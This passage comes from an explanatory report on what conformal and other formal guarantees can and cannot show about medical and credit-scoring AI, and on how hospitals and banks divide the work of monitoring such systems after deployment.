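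Researchers have begun to apply smoothing to medical AI. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) uses it on a model that answers questions about medical images. It adds noise only to the image, so a certificate covers small changes to the scan but not a doctor rewording the question. *CalCErt* (2026) certifies the model's confidence instead of its answer. A small change to a scan might raise the stated confidence from 60% to 95% without changing the diagnosis, and a clinic that sends only low-confidence cases to a doctor would then leave that scan unreviewed.

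## Where mathematical guarantees fall short of what regulators ask

A hospital could attach several of these guarantees to its sepsis alert and still not answer the FDA's question of whether the alert's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks for the patients who will encounter it. A conformal guarantee limits one kind of error, on average, for patients who resemble those in the calibration data (the held-back cases used to set the cut-off). Researchers have at least a partial remedy for most of the gaps these restrictions leave.

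### When the cases change

Conformal guarantees depend on exchangeability, which data from hospitals and markets routinely violate. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme example in models that predict chronic kidney disease. The models had a coverage target of 90% and reached 97% on data like the calibration data, but coverage fell to between 22% and 25% on MIMIC, a database of patients from a Boston hospital. Two of the models still gave a single, confident answer for at least 99% of those patients, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong.

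If developers know how the population has changed, they can reweight the calibration cases. Suppose an eye clinic calibrates on 1,000 photographs, 200 of them from patients over 70, and its prediction sets miss the true grade for 30% of the older patients and 5% of the younger ones. Overall coverage is 90%. If the clinic opens a branch where half the patients are over 70, coverage there falls to 82.5%. The clinic can count each older patient's photograph 2.5 times and each younger patient's 0.625 times, so that the calibration set matches the new branch's age mix, and then raise the cut-off until the weighted coverage is 90% again.

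Weighting by age works only if patients of the same age have the same risks as before. According to *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), the weights must also be known or very accurately estimated. This is easy for one age threshold but hard for dozens of blood results. If the disease has become more common, *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends weighting by its new frequency, which a clinic might take from recent patient records. Weighting cannot correct for a new camera whose images look unlike any in the calibration set, so the clinic then has to collect and grade new photographs.

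A guarantee can fail when the software changes, even if the patient population stays the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets, varying the temperature (how random the choice of words is) and the precision of the model's stored numbers. Changing either could break the guarantee. A supplier might make such changes just to save computing costs, so a hospital's contract should require notice of them.

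Detecting a shift in the data does not show how much coverage has been lost. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), standard indicators flagged a change in all eight tasks but barely correlated with the loss of coverage. How heavily a model relied on its most important input predicted the loss better, which suggests that a lender should worry most about a credit score that depends mainly on one variable.

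### Adapting as results come in

Gibbs and Candès developed a method that needs no knowledge of how the population has changed. It is the approach described earlier for trading limits, which tightens after each miss and loosens after each success. If αₜ is the error setting on day *t*, and errₜ is 1 when the true value falls outside that day's interval and 0 otherwise, the next day's setting is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

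where α is the target error rate and γ is the step size. Over *T* days, the average error differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (*T*γ)

The proof depends on the setting always staying between −γ and 1 + γ. If it falls below 0, the method gives an unbounded interval, which cannot miss, so the setting rises again. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty and certain to miss, so the setting falls. The setting's net change over *T* days is γ times the gap between the expected and actual number of misses. The net change is limited, so the gap is too, and dividing the limit on the net change by *T*γ gives the bound.

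This holds however the market behaves, but a year is too short for it to mean much. For a target error rate of 10%, starting at α₁ = 0.1, the results are:

| Step size γ | Bound after 250 trading days | Yearly miss rates the bound allows | Time until the bound falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.72 | 0% to 82% | 18,100 days, or about 72 years |
| 0.05 | 0.076 | 2.4% to 17.6% | 1,900 days, or almost 8 years |

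The larger step gives a more useful bound but makes the intervals erratic. Three misses in a row lower the setting from 0.1 to −0.035, and the method then gives unlimited intervals for the next seven trading days. A bank cannot use these intervals to set a loss limit because they include every possible loss.

The method does much better in practice than its yearly bound suggests. Gibbs and Candès used the smaller step to predict the volatility of 12 stocks and found that it performed well on all of them. They plotted four on which a fixed setting clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Over rolling two-year windows, the adaptive method's coverage stayed as close to 90% as chance alone would allow. However, a month in which every interval missed would lower a two-year average by less than four percentage points. Coverage also swung much more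 widely when they scored errors without dividing them by the predicted volatility.

A supervisor who accepts this evidence is relying more on experiments than on the theorem. Gibbs and Candès prove a stronger result, that coverage is close to its target at most times, but they assume that conditions change slowly. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that without such assumptions, the guarantee covers only the average over the whole stream of cases.

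The method also requires the true outcome after each prediction. A trading desk learns outcomes every day, but a lender waits one to two years. Gibbs and Candès list delayed outcomes as an open problem.

### Averages, groups and individuals

A system with 91.5% coverage for nine-tenths of patients and 76.5% for the rest still has 90% coverage overall. The gap between groups can be far larger when the outcome is rare. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) covers predictions of death in hospital from patients' first day in intensive care, using 106,488 records from 82 hospitals. One model's prediction sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients but only 16.1% of those who died, who made up less than 11% of the total.

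Setting separate cut-offs by outcome and level of risk raised coverage of deaths to 90.8%, but 63.7% of patients got a prediction set containing both "survives" and "dies", from which a doctor learns nothing.

A patient would prefer a guarantee that holds for people exactly like them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25, if they were right often enough for older patients.

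Earlier researchers had proved that no method can guarantee 95% coverage for every individual without assumptions about the data, unless its intervals are infinitely wide on average. If nobody in the calibration data has exactly the new patient's age, weight and blood results, the data can't rule out that people with those exact values respond quite differently from people with similar ones. A guarantee that holds in every possible case must allow for this, so the interval must include almost any outcome. Assuming that similar patients respond similarly makes narrower intervals possible, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption being true.

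Barber and colleagues studied a weaker guarantee: 95% coverage for every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to raise overall coverage to 99.5%, because even if the missed 0.5% of patients all belong to the same tenth, that tenth still has 95% coverage. Their main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, the 99.5% intervals are over 40% wider than 95% intervals. Extending the guarantee to groups as small as 1% of patients requires intervals almost 80% wider than the 95% ones.

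Guarantees for a limited list of groups are still possible. Barber and colleagues propose a version in which the hospital names the groups in advance, and the groups may overlap. The hospital calculates an interval for each group and gives every patient the widest one that applies, so an 82-year-old on dialysis gets the wider of the intervals for dialysis patients and for the over-80s. The intervals stay reasonably narrow if the list is simple enough for the amount of data. Coverage is still an average within each group, so it could be 95% for men over 80 and 85% for women over 80.

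A group's coverage can also differ between hospitals. A study by You and colleagues grouped patients by whether staff had recorded a particular measurement and set a separate cut-off for each group. With all test hospitals combined, this brought the worse-covered group closer to the target for all three kinds of model tested. Within individual hospitals, the gains were smaller for all three, and for one the method did slightly worse than a single cut-off, although that difference could be chance. One reason is that combined results can hide differences between hospitals, since 84% coverage at one and 96% at another can average 90%. A supplier's coverage figure for dialysis patients across 20 hospitals therefore doesn't establish the coverage at any one of them, or at a new hospital.

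### The property proved and the harm feared

Developers can prove a property only after writing it as a formula, and the formula may leave out the harm that people fear. The vancomycin proof described earlier, for example, covers overdosing but not underdosing.

Mathematical guarantees cover only some of the ways the hospital listed in which its alert could contribute to harm. Conformal risk control can limit the share of sepsis patients whom the alert misses. A similar calculation can limit false alarms, though there may be no threshold that satisfies both limits. Developers can account for late alarms by counting an alarm as correct only if it sounds before treatment starts. But if the laboratory feed fails, patients without results are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases, as the guarantee requires. Guarantees about the model's output also don't cover the harm that can result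 if nurses trust the alert and check less often on patients for whom it has not sounded.

A lender has the same difficulty with fairness. Proving that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score does not show that the score is fair. To prove fairness directly, the lender would first have to choose a definition. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that if two groups default at different rates, an imperfect score cannot be well calibrated for both groups while also giving good payers the same average score in each group, and likewise for defaulters. Somebody has to decide which of these conditions matters most, because that cannot be proved.

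The best response is to start from the list of harms, derive each property to be proved from it, and explain the connection in the safety case, where an independent reviewer can challenge it. A narrow proof is still useful in the safety case. If the reviewer accepts the assumptions behind the vancomycin proof, the hospital can concentrate its testing on underdosing.

### Generated text

A clinical note has many acceptable wordings, so developers cannot list the possible answers and guarantee that the right one is among them. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes a common alternative, conformal factuality, which splits an answer into claims, scores each for reliability and deletes those below a cut-off. To set the cut-off, developers take, say, 100 answers whose claims they have already checked, and for each one find the lowest cut-off at which every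 remaining claim is true. They then use the 91st smallest of these 100 values for new answers. If a new answer is exchangeable with the old ones, it has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claim after filtering.

An empty answer contains no false claims, so a filter can meet a factuality target by removing every claim. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that strict targets often left answers empty or too thin to be useful. When filters were calibrated on text from a different model, the share of fully true answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Planting plausible falsehoods among the claims lowered that share sharply. Adding similar falsehoods to the calibration data could bring it back to the target, but many more answers then came out empty.

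Deleting claims can also damage those that remain. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that judging each claim separately is adequate for recalling facts, as in a short biography, but not for reasoning in which later statements depend on earlier ones. For example, if the filter deletes "the patient has kidney disease" from a note, "the dose should therefore be lower" loses its justification. Developers often ask a language model to repair the gaps, but *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that this may introduce new false claims. Its method instead adjusts how the model generates answers, so nothing needs to be deleted afterwards.

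For medical summaries, it seems better to keep the draft and flag the doubtful parts for a clinician. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a system that flags summary sentences the source may not support and source sentences the summary may have wrongly left out. They set a 15% limit for each kind of error. Across five document collections, 6% to 13% of summaries contained an unsupported sentence that the system had not flagged, and it flagged only 8% to 24% of sentences.

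Omissions were harder. On average, the system failed to flag 2% to 10% of important omissions, well within the limit. But on the three collections of longer documents, it had to highlight 62% to 72% of the source sentences to achieve this, so the reviewer would reread most of the record. Even then, it left at least one important omission unflagged in 56% to 94% of long documents.

These guarantees also depend on who decides what counts as an error. Bedi and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5, to label errors in the calibration data, then compared its labels with those of two clinicians on a small sample. According to one clinician's labels, 6.7% of omissions in notes of doctor-patient conversations went unflagged. According to the other's, 21.0% did, which is over the limit. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) distinguishes fabrication from medical inference. If a patient describes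 a fever and a painful cough, and the note records "possible pneumonia", a strict checker would count an error where a doctor might see ordinary reasoning.

A mathematical guarantee can be almost irrelevant to patients if it relies on a poor automatic checker. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) asked radiologists to judge 970 AI-written reports on 97 chest X-ray studies, and the radiologists found 39% acceptable. Earlier conformal methods had used a tool called CheXbert to decide which reports were acceptable, but its scores showed no positive relation to the radiologists' judgements. One reason may be that CheXbert compares each report with the original human one, and the radiologists also found 30 of the 97 originals unacceptable.

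Kontogeorgis and colleagues then used CheXbert to calibrate methods that offer a doctor a set of reports, with a target that 70% of sets include at least one good report. One method met the target by offering nearly all of the ten available reports. Another offered about five, and the radiologists judged that 67% to 68% of its sets contained an acceptable report, so a doctor would find none in about a third of cases. The researchers conclude that conformal guarantees apply "to the defined loss, not automatically to clinical safety". Another automatic measure, GREEN, which focuses on errors that matter clinically, agreed much better with the radiologists, so improving the automatic measure is a promising remedy. But the researchers do not consider any of the measures a replacement for expert review.

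### The people around the model

A guarantee about a model's output does not extend to what people do with it. If the sepsis alert catches 90% of cases but nurses act promptly on 70% of its correct alarms, the alert leads to prompt action for 63% of patients with sepsis. That figure overstates the benefit, because staff would have recognised sepsis in some of those patients without the alert.

It is hard to predict how a guarantee will affect a clinician's decisions. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that researchers have prioritised coverage over properties that might help people more, such as leading to less harmful decisions, and know too little about how people use prediction sets. Bedi and colleagues ran a small trial of their flags in which three clinicians carried out 75 reviews. With the flags, clinicians and the system together identified 79% of important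 omissions, compared with 50% for clinicians alone, and reviews took no longer. The clinicians' own detection rose from 50% to 60%, which could be chance. They edited flagged and unflagged false sentences at similar rates, so it is unclear whether the flags improved the final notes.

One remedy is to include the person using the AI in the mathematics. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) starts with the answers a human expert considers plausible and combines them with the AI's into a single set, with safeguards against making the expert's set worse. This method suits a radiologist choosing among diagnoses better than a nurse deciding which alarm to answer first. For alarms on a ward, a trial of the whole workflow is more informative.

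### Duties that are not about error rates

Some legal duties do not concern error rates. Under Regulation B, an American lender that refuses an applicant must be able to give the specific, principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. A lender with a provably accurate score could still breach this rule.

Formal methods can support a stated reason for denying credit without showing that it was the principal one. Suppose an applicant scores 580 and needs 600, and a verifier proves that raising their earnings to the average would add 25 points and that clearing a credit card debt would add 30. Either change would have been enough, so which one counts as the principal reason depends on what the lender compares the applicant with. How useful the explanation is also depends on whether the applicant can understand it.

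The bank guidance SR 26-2 also asks for "effective challenge" by independent experts. A bank can document who these experts were and what they changed, but no theorem establishes whether they were willing to object.

The table matches some of the main requirements with the formal method that comes closest to each.

| Requirement | Nearest formal method | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| FDA: probable benefits outweigh probable risks | Conformal risk control on missed cases | Whether patients do better, and the harm from false alarms |
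| FDA: over 87% of glucose readings within 20% of the true level | A 95% confidence limit from test readings | Accuracy for users unlike those in the test |
| EU Medical Device Regulation: repeatable, reliable performance | Formal verification or randomised smoothing | Whether the stable answers are right |
| EU AI Act: consistent accuracy throughout a system's life | Adaptive conformal inference | Accuracy in a given month, for a given group, or while outcomes are unknown |
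| Basel: losses beyond the limit on about 1% of days | Adaptive conformal inference | How large those losses are, and whether they cluster in a crisis |
| SR 26-2: compare predictions with outcomes and challenge the model | Statistical tests for a fall in performance | Whether the reviewers are competent and the bank listens |
| Regulation B: specific reasons for refusing credit | Proof that a stated change would alter the decision | Which reason was the principal one |

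### Should formal guarantees become standard evidence?

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring of predictive AI in healthcare should use statistical tests with known error rates. They cite a review that found plans for surveillance after release for only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools, and they describe current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive. If a tool's performance has not fallen by more than a set margin, such a test might raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time. Two auditors applying the same test to the same data would reach the same conclusion, whereas two clinicians relying on their impressions might not.

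They are sceptical, however, of conformal methods for monitoring. These methods assume exchangeability, which they say is easily violated in hospitals, and detect a problem only after performance has degraded, without showing which patients are affected. The kidney disease study is more favourable, because coverage fell from 97% to 22%, an obvious sign that something was wrong. But measuring coverage requires the true outcomes, so the sign may come late.

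The tests that Dolin and colleagues favour assume independent cases within each period. They do not yet extend to generative AI, and effects on patients must be studied separately. The hospital must also use clinical judgement to decide how large a fall in performance matters.

The opposing view is that regulators ask for reasonable assurance, and that expert judgement and careful follow-up provide this better than theorems do. The Federal Reserve and other bank agencies accept in SR 26-2 that "material model risk can remain" even after rigorous validation. They advise people who rely on a model to understand its limitations, keep checking its performance and supplement it with other analysis. This approach can respond to harms that nobody had specified mathematically, and it does not break down when exchangeability fails.

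But judgement also has a poor record, as hospitals' adoption of the first Epic sepsis model showed. A numerical guarantee at least commits the supplier to a claim that someone can later disprove, while "our experts are satisfied" is much harder to refute.

Dolin and colleagues seem right about the evidence, but their opponents seem right about the final decision. A regulator could reasonably make formal guarantees standard where the requirement is itself a frequency and outcomes are known quickly, as with glucose readings and trading losses. For most other uses, a guarantee belongs in the safety case alongside other evidence, and the safety case should state which error the guarantee limits, for whom, and how the deployer will notice if its assumptions fail. The hospital might recalculate its limit on missed cases after every 200 new sepsis cases, about twice a year, but it would still need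 a trial to find out whether the alert helps patients.

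## Deciding who monitors and dividing the work

Someone has to recalculate the hospital's limit on missed cases after every 200 sepsis cases, but many hospitals don't assign this work to anyone. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) concludes that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI they use. Funding for this work is rare, and rules requiring it are even rarer.

### From a list to a contract

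The work starts with a list of every AI system in use. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 American hospitals and found that those using AI applied it to about nine of 16 listed tasks on average. Of these hospitals, 75% had tools from the company that supplies their electronic records, 88% had tools from other companies and 51% had developed their own, so no single department is likely to know about all of them. Purchasing records also miss AI features that a supplier adds to software the hospital already owns. Participants in the NIST workshops run by Rao and colleagues also raised the problem of staff using AI tools through personal accounts. A useful entry records the system's purpose, supplier and version, who acts on its output, and when someone last checked it.

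The organisation then ranks the systems by what an error could do, since it cannot check all of them with equal care.

| System | What an error could do | Who might catch it first | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Delay treatment of a deadly condition | Nurses, if they still check patients without an alarm | High |
| Credit score | Refuse good payers or approve loans that fail | Nobody, for most applicants | High |
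| Software that drafts clinical notes | Put a wrong dose or allergy in the record | The doctor who signs the note | High, until the hospital knows how often doctors catch errors |
| Appointment scheduling | Make a patient wait longer | The patient or a clerk | Low, unless it also decides who is urgent |

The note-drafting software is the easiest to rank too low, because a doctor signs every note. Marcus Schabacker, who runs the patient-safety organisation ECRI, has questioned how much protection a nominal human review provides, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Requiring a clinician to look at every X-ray that AI has interpreted doesn't show how often the clinician catches a serious error. A hospital could find out by giving doctors test cases with known errors, and lower the system's rank if they do well.

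Each system also needs one named owner with time for the job. ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office, reported that three-quarters of hospitals had several bodies accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Several committees may examine a system more thoroughly than one would, but each can assume that another is watching it. A senior nurse is probably a better owner for the sepsis alert than the IT department, which would notice a broken laboratory feed but not that nurses had stopped responding to alarms. The owner should know in advance who may switch the system off.

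The contract is the deployer's best chance to obtain information that only the supplier has. For either of the worked examples, it should oblige the supplier to:

- state the system's baseline accuracy, with margins of error
- give notice before changing the model, its inputs or its settings, and allow time to retest it
- provide the score, time and software version for every prediction
- share the results of its monitoring at other customers' sites

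Both sides also have to agree how long to keep these records. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025, *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*). That is long enough for a sepsis alert, but a lender that deleted its scores after six months would have nothing to compare with the eventual defaults.

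### The division of work in medicine and banking

In the EU, the manufacturer of a medical device is formally responsible for surveillance. It must collect and assess data on the device's quality, performance and safety throughout its life, in proportion to the risk. It must also report serious incidents, look for trends in minor ones, and gather clinical data that could reveal unknown risks or long-term side effects. The AI Act also requires it to run a monitoring system designed for AI.

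The hospital's legal share of the work is smaller. As a deployer under the AI Act, it must follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, maintain the quality of its input data, watch for unexpected outputs and report incidents. Cuocolo and colleagues cite a European survey in which only 29% of radiologists and other users of AI devices considered themselves familiar with the medical device rules and surveillance.

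In practice the hospital does the monitoring that the manufacturer cannot, because only the hospital sees what happens to its patients. The Norwegian health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, advises organisations to record where predictions differ from outcomes, check that incoming data are complete and in the expected format, and run each new version of the software on a fixed set of test cases. The test cases are a simple way to find out whether an update has changed the software's answers, but they can't show whether the patients have changed, so the directorate also recommends periodic checks against clinical data.

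Banks also divide the work among their own staff. Usually, the people who build or run a model check it first, independent validators test it again, and internal auditors check that both groups did their jobs. For the credit score, the lending team might compare defaults in each band with the predictions every month. Once a year, a validator would repeat the calculation from the raw data and question the thresholds. An auditor would pick a few months in which defaults exceeded a threshold and find out whether anyone acted.

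Under SR 26-2, a bank still has this work to do even if it buys the score from a supplier. If the supplier keeps its formula secret, the bank can still compare the scores with what its own borrowers did. Hospitals could usefully copy part of this arrangement. The doctors who campaigned for a sepsis alert are poorly placed to judge it, so a clinician from another department could redo their figures once a year.

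### What each side cannot see

Suppose the share of admissions that trigger the sepsis alert rises from 11.5%, the rate in the worked example, to 17% in a month. Neither the supplier nor the hospital can explain the rise alone. The supplier may see the extra alerts but not whether more patients have sepsis. The hospital can review the records and find that sepsis is no more common than before, but it can't see whether an update changed how the model treats missing blood results.

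Generative AI often adds a third organisation, because the company that sells a note-drafting tool may build it on another developer's model. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that model developers don't know how people use their models unless deployers monitor use and report back. The law can also prevent sharing, because activity logs may contain personal data that the deployer cannot pass on without consent, and a supplier may have promised business customers to keep their information private.

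In November 2026 AdvaMed, the American trade association for device makers, approved voluntary practices for access to the hospital data that suppliers need to monitor and improve their products, according to NewsBreak's *AdvaMed approves voluntary data access best practices for medtech companies*. These practices will matter only if hospitals and suppliers write them into contracts. A hospital that agrees to provide outcome data should ask for information about the model in return.

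### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of AI systems into six kinds. The examples below apply them to the sepsis alert and the credit score.

| Kind | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does the alert still catch 80% of sepsis cases? |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Do laboratory results reach the model on time? |
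| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Do nurses still examine flagged patients? |
| Security | Weakness to attack and misuse | Can applicants falsify the data behind their scores? |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | Can the lender give specific reasons for each refusal? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Has lending dried up in some neighbourhoods? |

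The researchers developed these categories from an initial 23 papers and then from three workshops in April and May 2025. Two small workshops had 33 federal staff and 26 outside experts, and a larger one had 157 attendees. These figures add up to 216, but NIST gives a total of over 250. The reading list grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme. This method is good at finding problems that practitioners worry about, but it cannot measure how common they are. The study also focuses on generative AI.

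Some barriers affect all six kinds of monitoring. Practitioners lack trusted standards, and a measure that suits one use may not suit another. They cannot inspect the inner workings of many models they use, and suppliers release new features faster than deployers can check them. Competition pushes companies to move quickly, and they have little incentive to publicise their incidents. Monitoring also costs money and needs skilled staff, who are hard to hire. One participant described waiting months for approval to begin a field study, even one exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects.

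Other barriers are specific to one kind of monitoring. Functionality monitoring lacks reliable correct answers to compare against, and it is unclear what the baseline should be or how large a fall in performance should trigger a review. Operational monitoring is difficult when the logs are scattered across several computer systems. For human factors, workshop participants warned that most users ignore pop-up surveys and that those who respond tend to be unhappy. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

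Who should monitor is still an open question. Participants raised it several times and also asked who could act on a problem once someone had found it, but the report does not answer either question. For a hospital, the practical way to answer them is with the list, the named owner and the contract.

### What hospitals and banks do now

Dolin and colleagues say that only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools have a surveillance plan, but the figure shows how little the public can learn about monitoring rather than how little takes place. It comes from a review published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2024, which examined the FDA's public documents on 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023 and found a prospective study for surveillance after release for 62 of them. A study is more specific than a plan, and a manufacturer may monitor a device without this appearing in the public document.

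In *Health Affairs* in January 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues reported that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those got them from the supplier of their electronic records. Among the users, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias, so about a quarter of all hospitals were using predictive models without a local check of accuracy. The data came from a 2023 survey that 2,425 hospitals answered, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health.

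Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to check them than hospitals that used models from their health record supplier. Wealthier hospitals and those in larger groups also checked more. Staff who can build a model presumably know how to test one, so the pattern may reflect skills and money more than trust in suppliers.

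ASTP found that 71% of hospitals were using predictive AI built into their electronic records by 2024. Most evaluated their models for accuracy and bias and did some checking after introducing them, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. A hospital that checks its sepsis alert but ignores eight other tools still counts as one that monitors. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a national sample in which 58.1% of hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and reports that most of these had no continuous way to detect drift.

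The Digital Medicine Society's *DiMe launches Operationalizing AI Governance in Healthcare* (2026) cites a survey of more than 230 health systems, 82% of which had little or no process for governing the AI they already used. The society was launching a project to supply such processes, so it had reason to choose a stark number. The figure is bleaker than ASTP's but doesn't contradict it, since a hospital can have several accountable committees and no working procedure.

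Most of this evidence on monitoring concerns predictive AI, but hospitals are adopting generative AI fastest. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier, mostly to draft notes from recordings of appointments.

Less is public about banks, partly because supervisors keep their examinations confidential. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 84% had someone accountable for their approach to AI, but 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used. Outside suppliers provided the AI for about a third of uses. Firms seem to find it easier to appoint an accountable person than to give that person enough information.

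American examiners may soon ask smaller banks about this more often. In September 2026 the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, including many too small to be the main focus of SR 26-2.

### Sharing the work

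Hospitals can learn much faster by pooling their monitoring data. A single hospital needs a year to collect the 370 sepsis cases for the sensitivity test described earlier, but twenty similar hospitals would collect them in under three weeks. Comparing sites also helps to locate a fault. If sensitivity falls at one hospital, the cause is probably local, such as a new laboratory system, but if it falls at every hospital on the same day, the most likely cause is the supplier's latest update.

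Radiology is well suited to shared registries because a radiologist usually writes a report on the same image that the AI reads. The American College of Radiology runs one called Assess-AI, which compares AI results with radiologists' reports and lets a hospital compare itself with others. The registry measures agreement with radiologists, who can also be wrong.

The European Society of Radiology wants suppliers to share more. Cuocolo and colleagues set out its 12 recommendations, which 14 experts from the society's own groups agreed over two rounds of voting. Suppliers should provide a monitoring platform on the day a device goes into use, use it to show the device's baseline accuracy with margins of error, and let every customer request combined performance data. Hospitals should collect data through dedicated staff or semi-automated systems instead of volunteers. The society also wants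 common technical standards, so that a radiology department with ten AI products doesn't need ten separate monitoring screens.

These recommendations are not binding, and the panel was made up of the people who would benefit from them. They are still a good starting point for a contract. The weakest is probably the suggested interval of 6 to 12 months between suppliers' reviews. At one case a day, the example hospital would see about 180 patients with sepsis in six months, so its own staff would have to check more often.

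In the United States, the FDA is paying ECRI to run a shared monitoring system (ECRI, 2026). ECRI will recruit hospitals across the country until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data on the AI devices they use, publish the results on a public website, and test some devices in its own laboratory. Unless the hospitals already hold suitable data, a full year of results is unlikely before 2028. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, so the project will probably cover only a small share at first. The hospitals that volunteer may also be better at monitoring than average, which would make the published results look better than typical performance.

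Another FDA contract supports a narrower project at the University of Maryland. Researchers there will use nearly 6,000 patient records and public data to test AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs, and will deliberately try to make it fail. The contract is worth $750,000 (Holland, 2026, *UMD Computer Scientists Receive 2 Federal Awards*), which is more than most hospitals could spend on evaluating AI for a single condition.

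### The cost, and what small organisations can manage

There are few published figures on how much staff time routine monitoring takes, but a rough estimate is possible. If clinicians review 150 patient records a month to check the sepsis alert, at 20 minutes each, the work takes 50 hours. Doing the same for nine AI systems would take 450 hours a month, or about three full-time posts. If the hospital reviews only the two most consequential systems this closely and spends four hours a month on each of the other seven, the total is 128 hours, which is less than one post.

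Someone has to pay for that post. The American Hospital Association told the government in February 2026 that Medicare payments do not fully cover the cost of AI tools, including the time clinicians spend validating them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AHA urges HHS to align AI rules with existing healthcare regulations*. The association has an interest in higher payments, but other evidence suggests that cost discourages checking. *Who moved my scan?* (2025) argues that the expense and paperwork of reassessing AI after its introduction almost always lead organisations to restrict how they use it rather than retrain or revalidate it.

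Even a small hospital can choose products that similar hospitals already use and ask those hospitals for their results. Each week, a nurse can count the alarms and the patients who received no score, which takes minutes and would reveal a broken data feed. Once or twice a year, clinicians can review a sample of records, and the hospital can join a registry that compares its results with others'. The Digital Medicine Society plans to publish free templates for organisations of any size, so a small hospital would not have to write its own.

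Small banks have a different problem. The calculation is easy, but they make too few loans to detect a change quickly. A bank that makes 1,000 loans a year with a predicted default rate of 3% expects 30 defaults, and chance alone could move the count by about ten in either direction. A real rise to 4% would add only ten, so the bank might not recognise it for years. The supplier of the score can detect the same rise within months if many lenders send it their outcomes. A small bank should therefore ask for the supplier's pooled results, broken down by type of borrower, and check that its own defaults are consistent with them. If the supplier refuses, the bank should consider buying a different score.

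## Choosing what to measure and when to raise an alarm

A hospital or bank that monitors an AI system has to choose what to measure and how large a change should make it act. Both choices are easier when the true outcome becomes known, as it does within days for sepsis and within a year or two for a loan.

### Inputs, outputs and performance

As soon as the system runs, staff can record the model's inputs, such as patients' ages and blood results, and its outputs, which are its scores and alarms. Performance is how well the outputs match the true outcomes. It matters most to patients and lenders, but staff can't measure it until the outcomes are known, and someone often has to be paid to establish them.

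Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, define all monitoring as comparison. Staff compare recent inputs and outputs with those from a reference period and raise an alarm if the difference is larger than a threshold. They also compare a performance measure, such as accuracy, with its value when the model was validated, and raise an alarm if it has fallen by more than a set margin.

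A change in inputs need not mean worse results. The model may barely use the input that changed, or it may work equally well on the new mix of patients. Two changes can also cancel out. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of credit applicants who have lower incomes on average than before but also fewer debts, so their overall risk of default is the same. It also describes a score that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender starts checking everyone's credit file for marketing, every applicant gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. An input alarm would go off, but it would not show whether the customers had really changed.

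The reverse happens in concept drift, as when interest rates rise sharply: the inputs look stable while the score gets worse.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, compared the two kinds of monitoring on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. They tracked the AUROC of a model for detecting 14 conditions, and separately tested whether recent images and model outputs differed from earlier ones. The test detected the first wave of COVID-19, after a delay, but the AUROC hardly moved.

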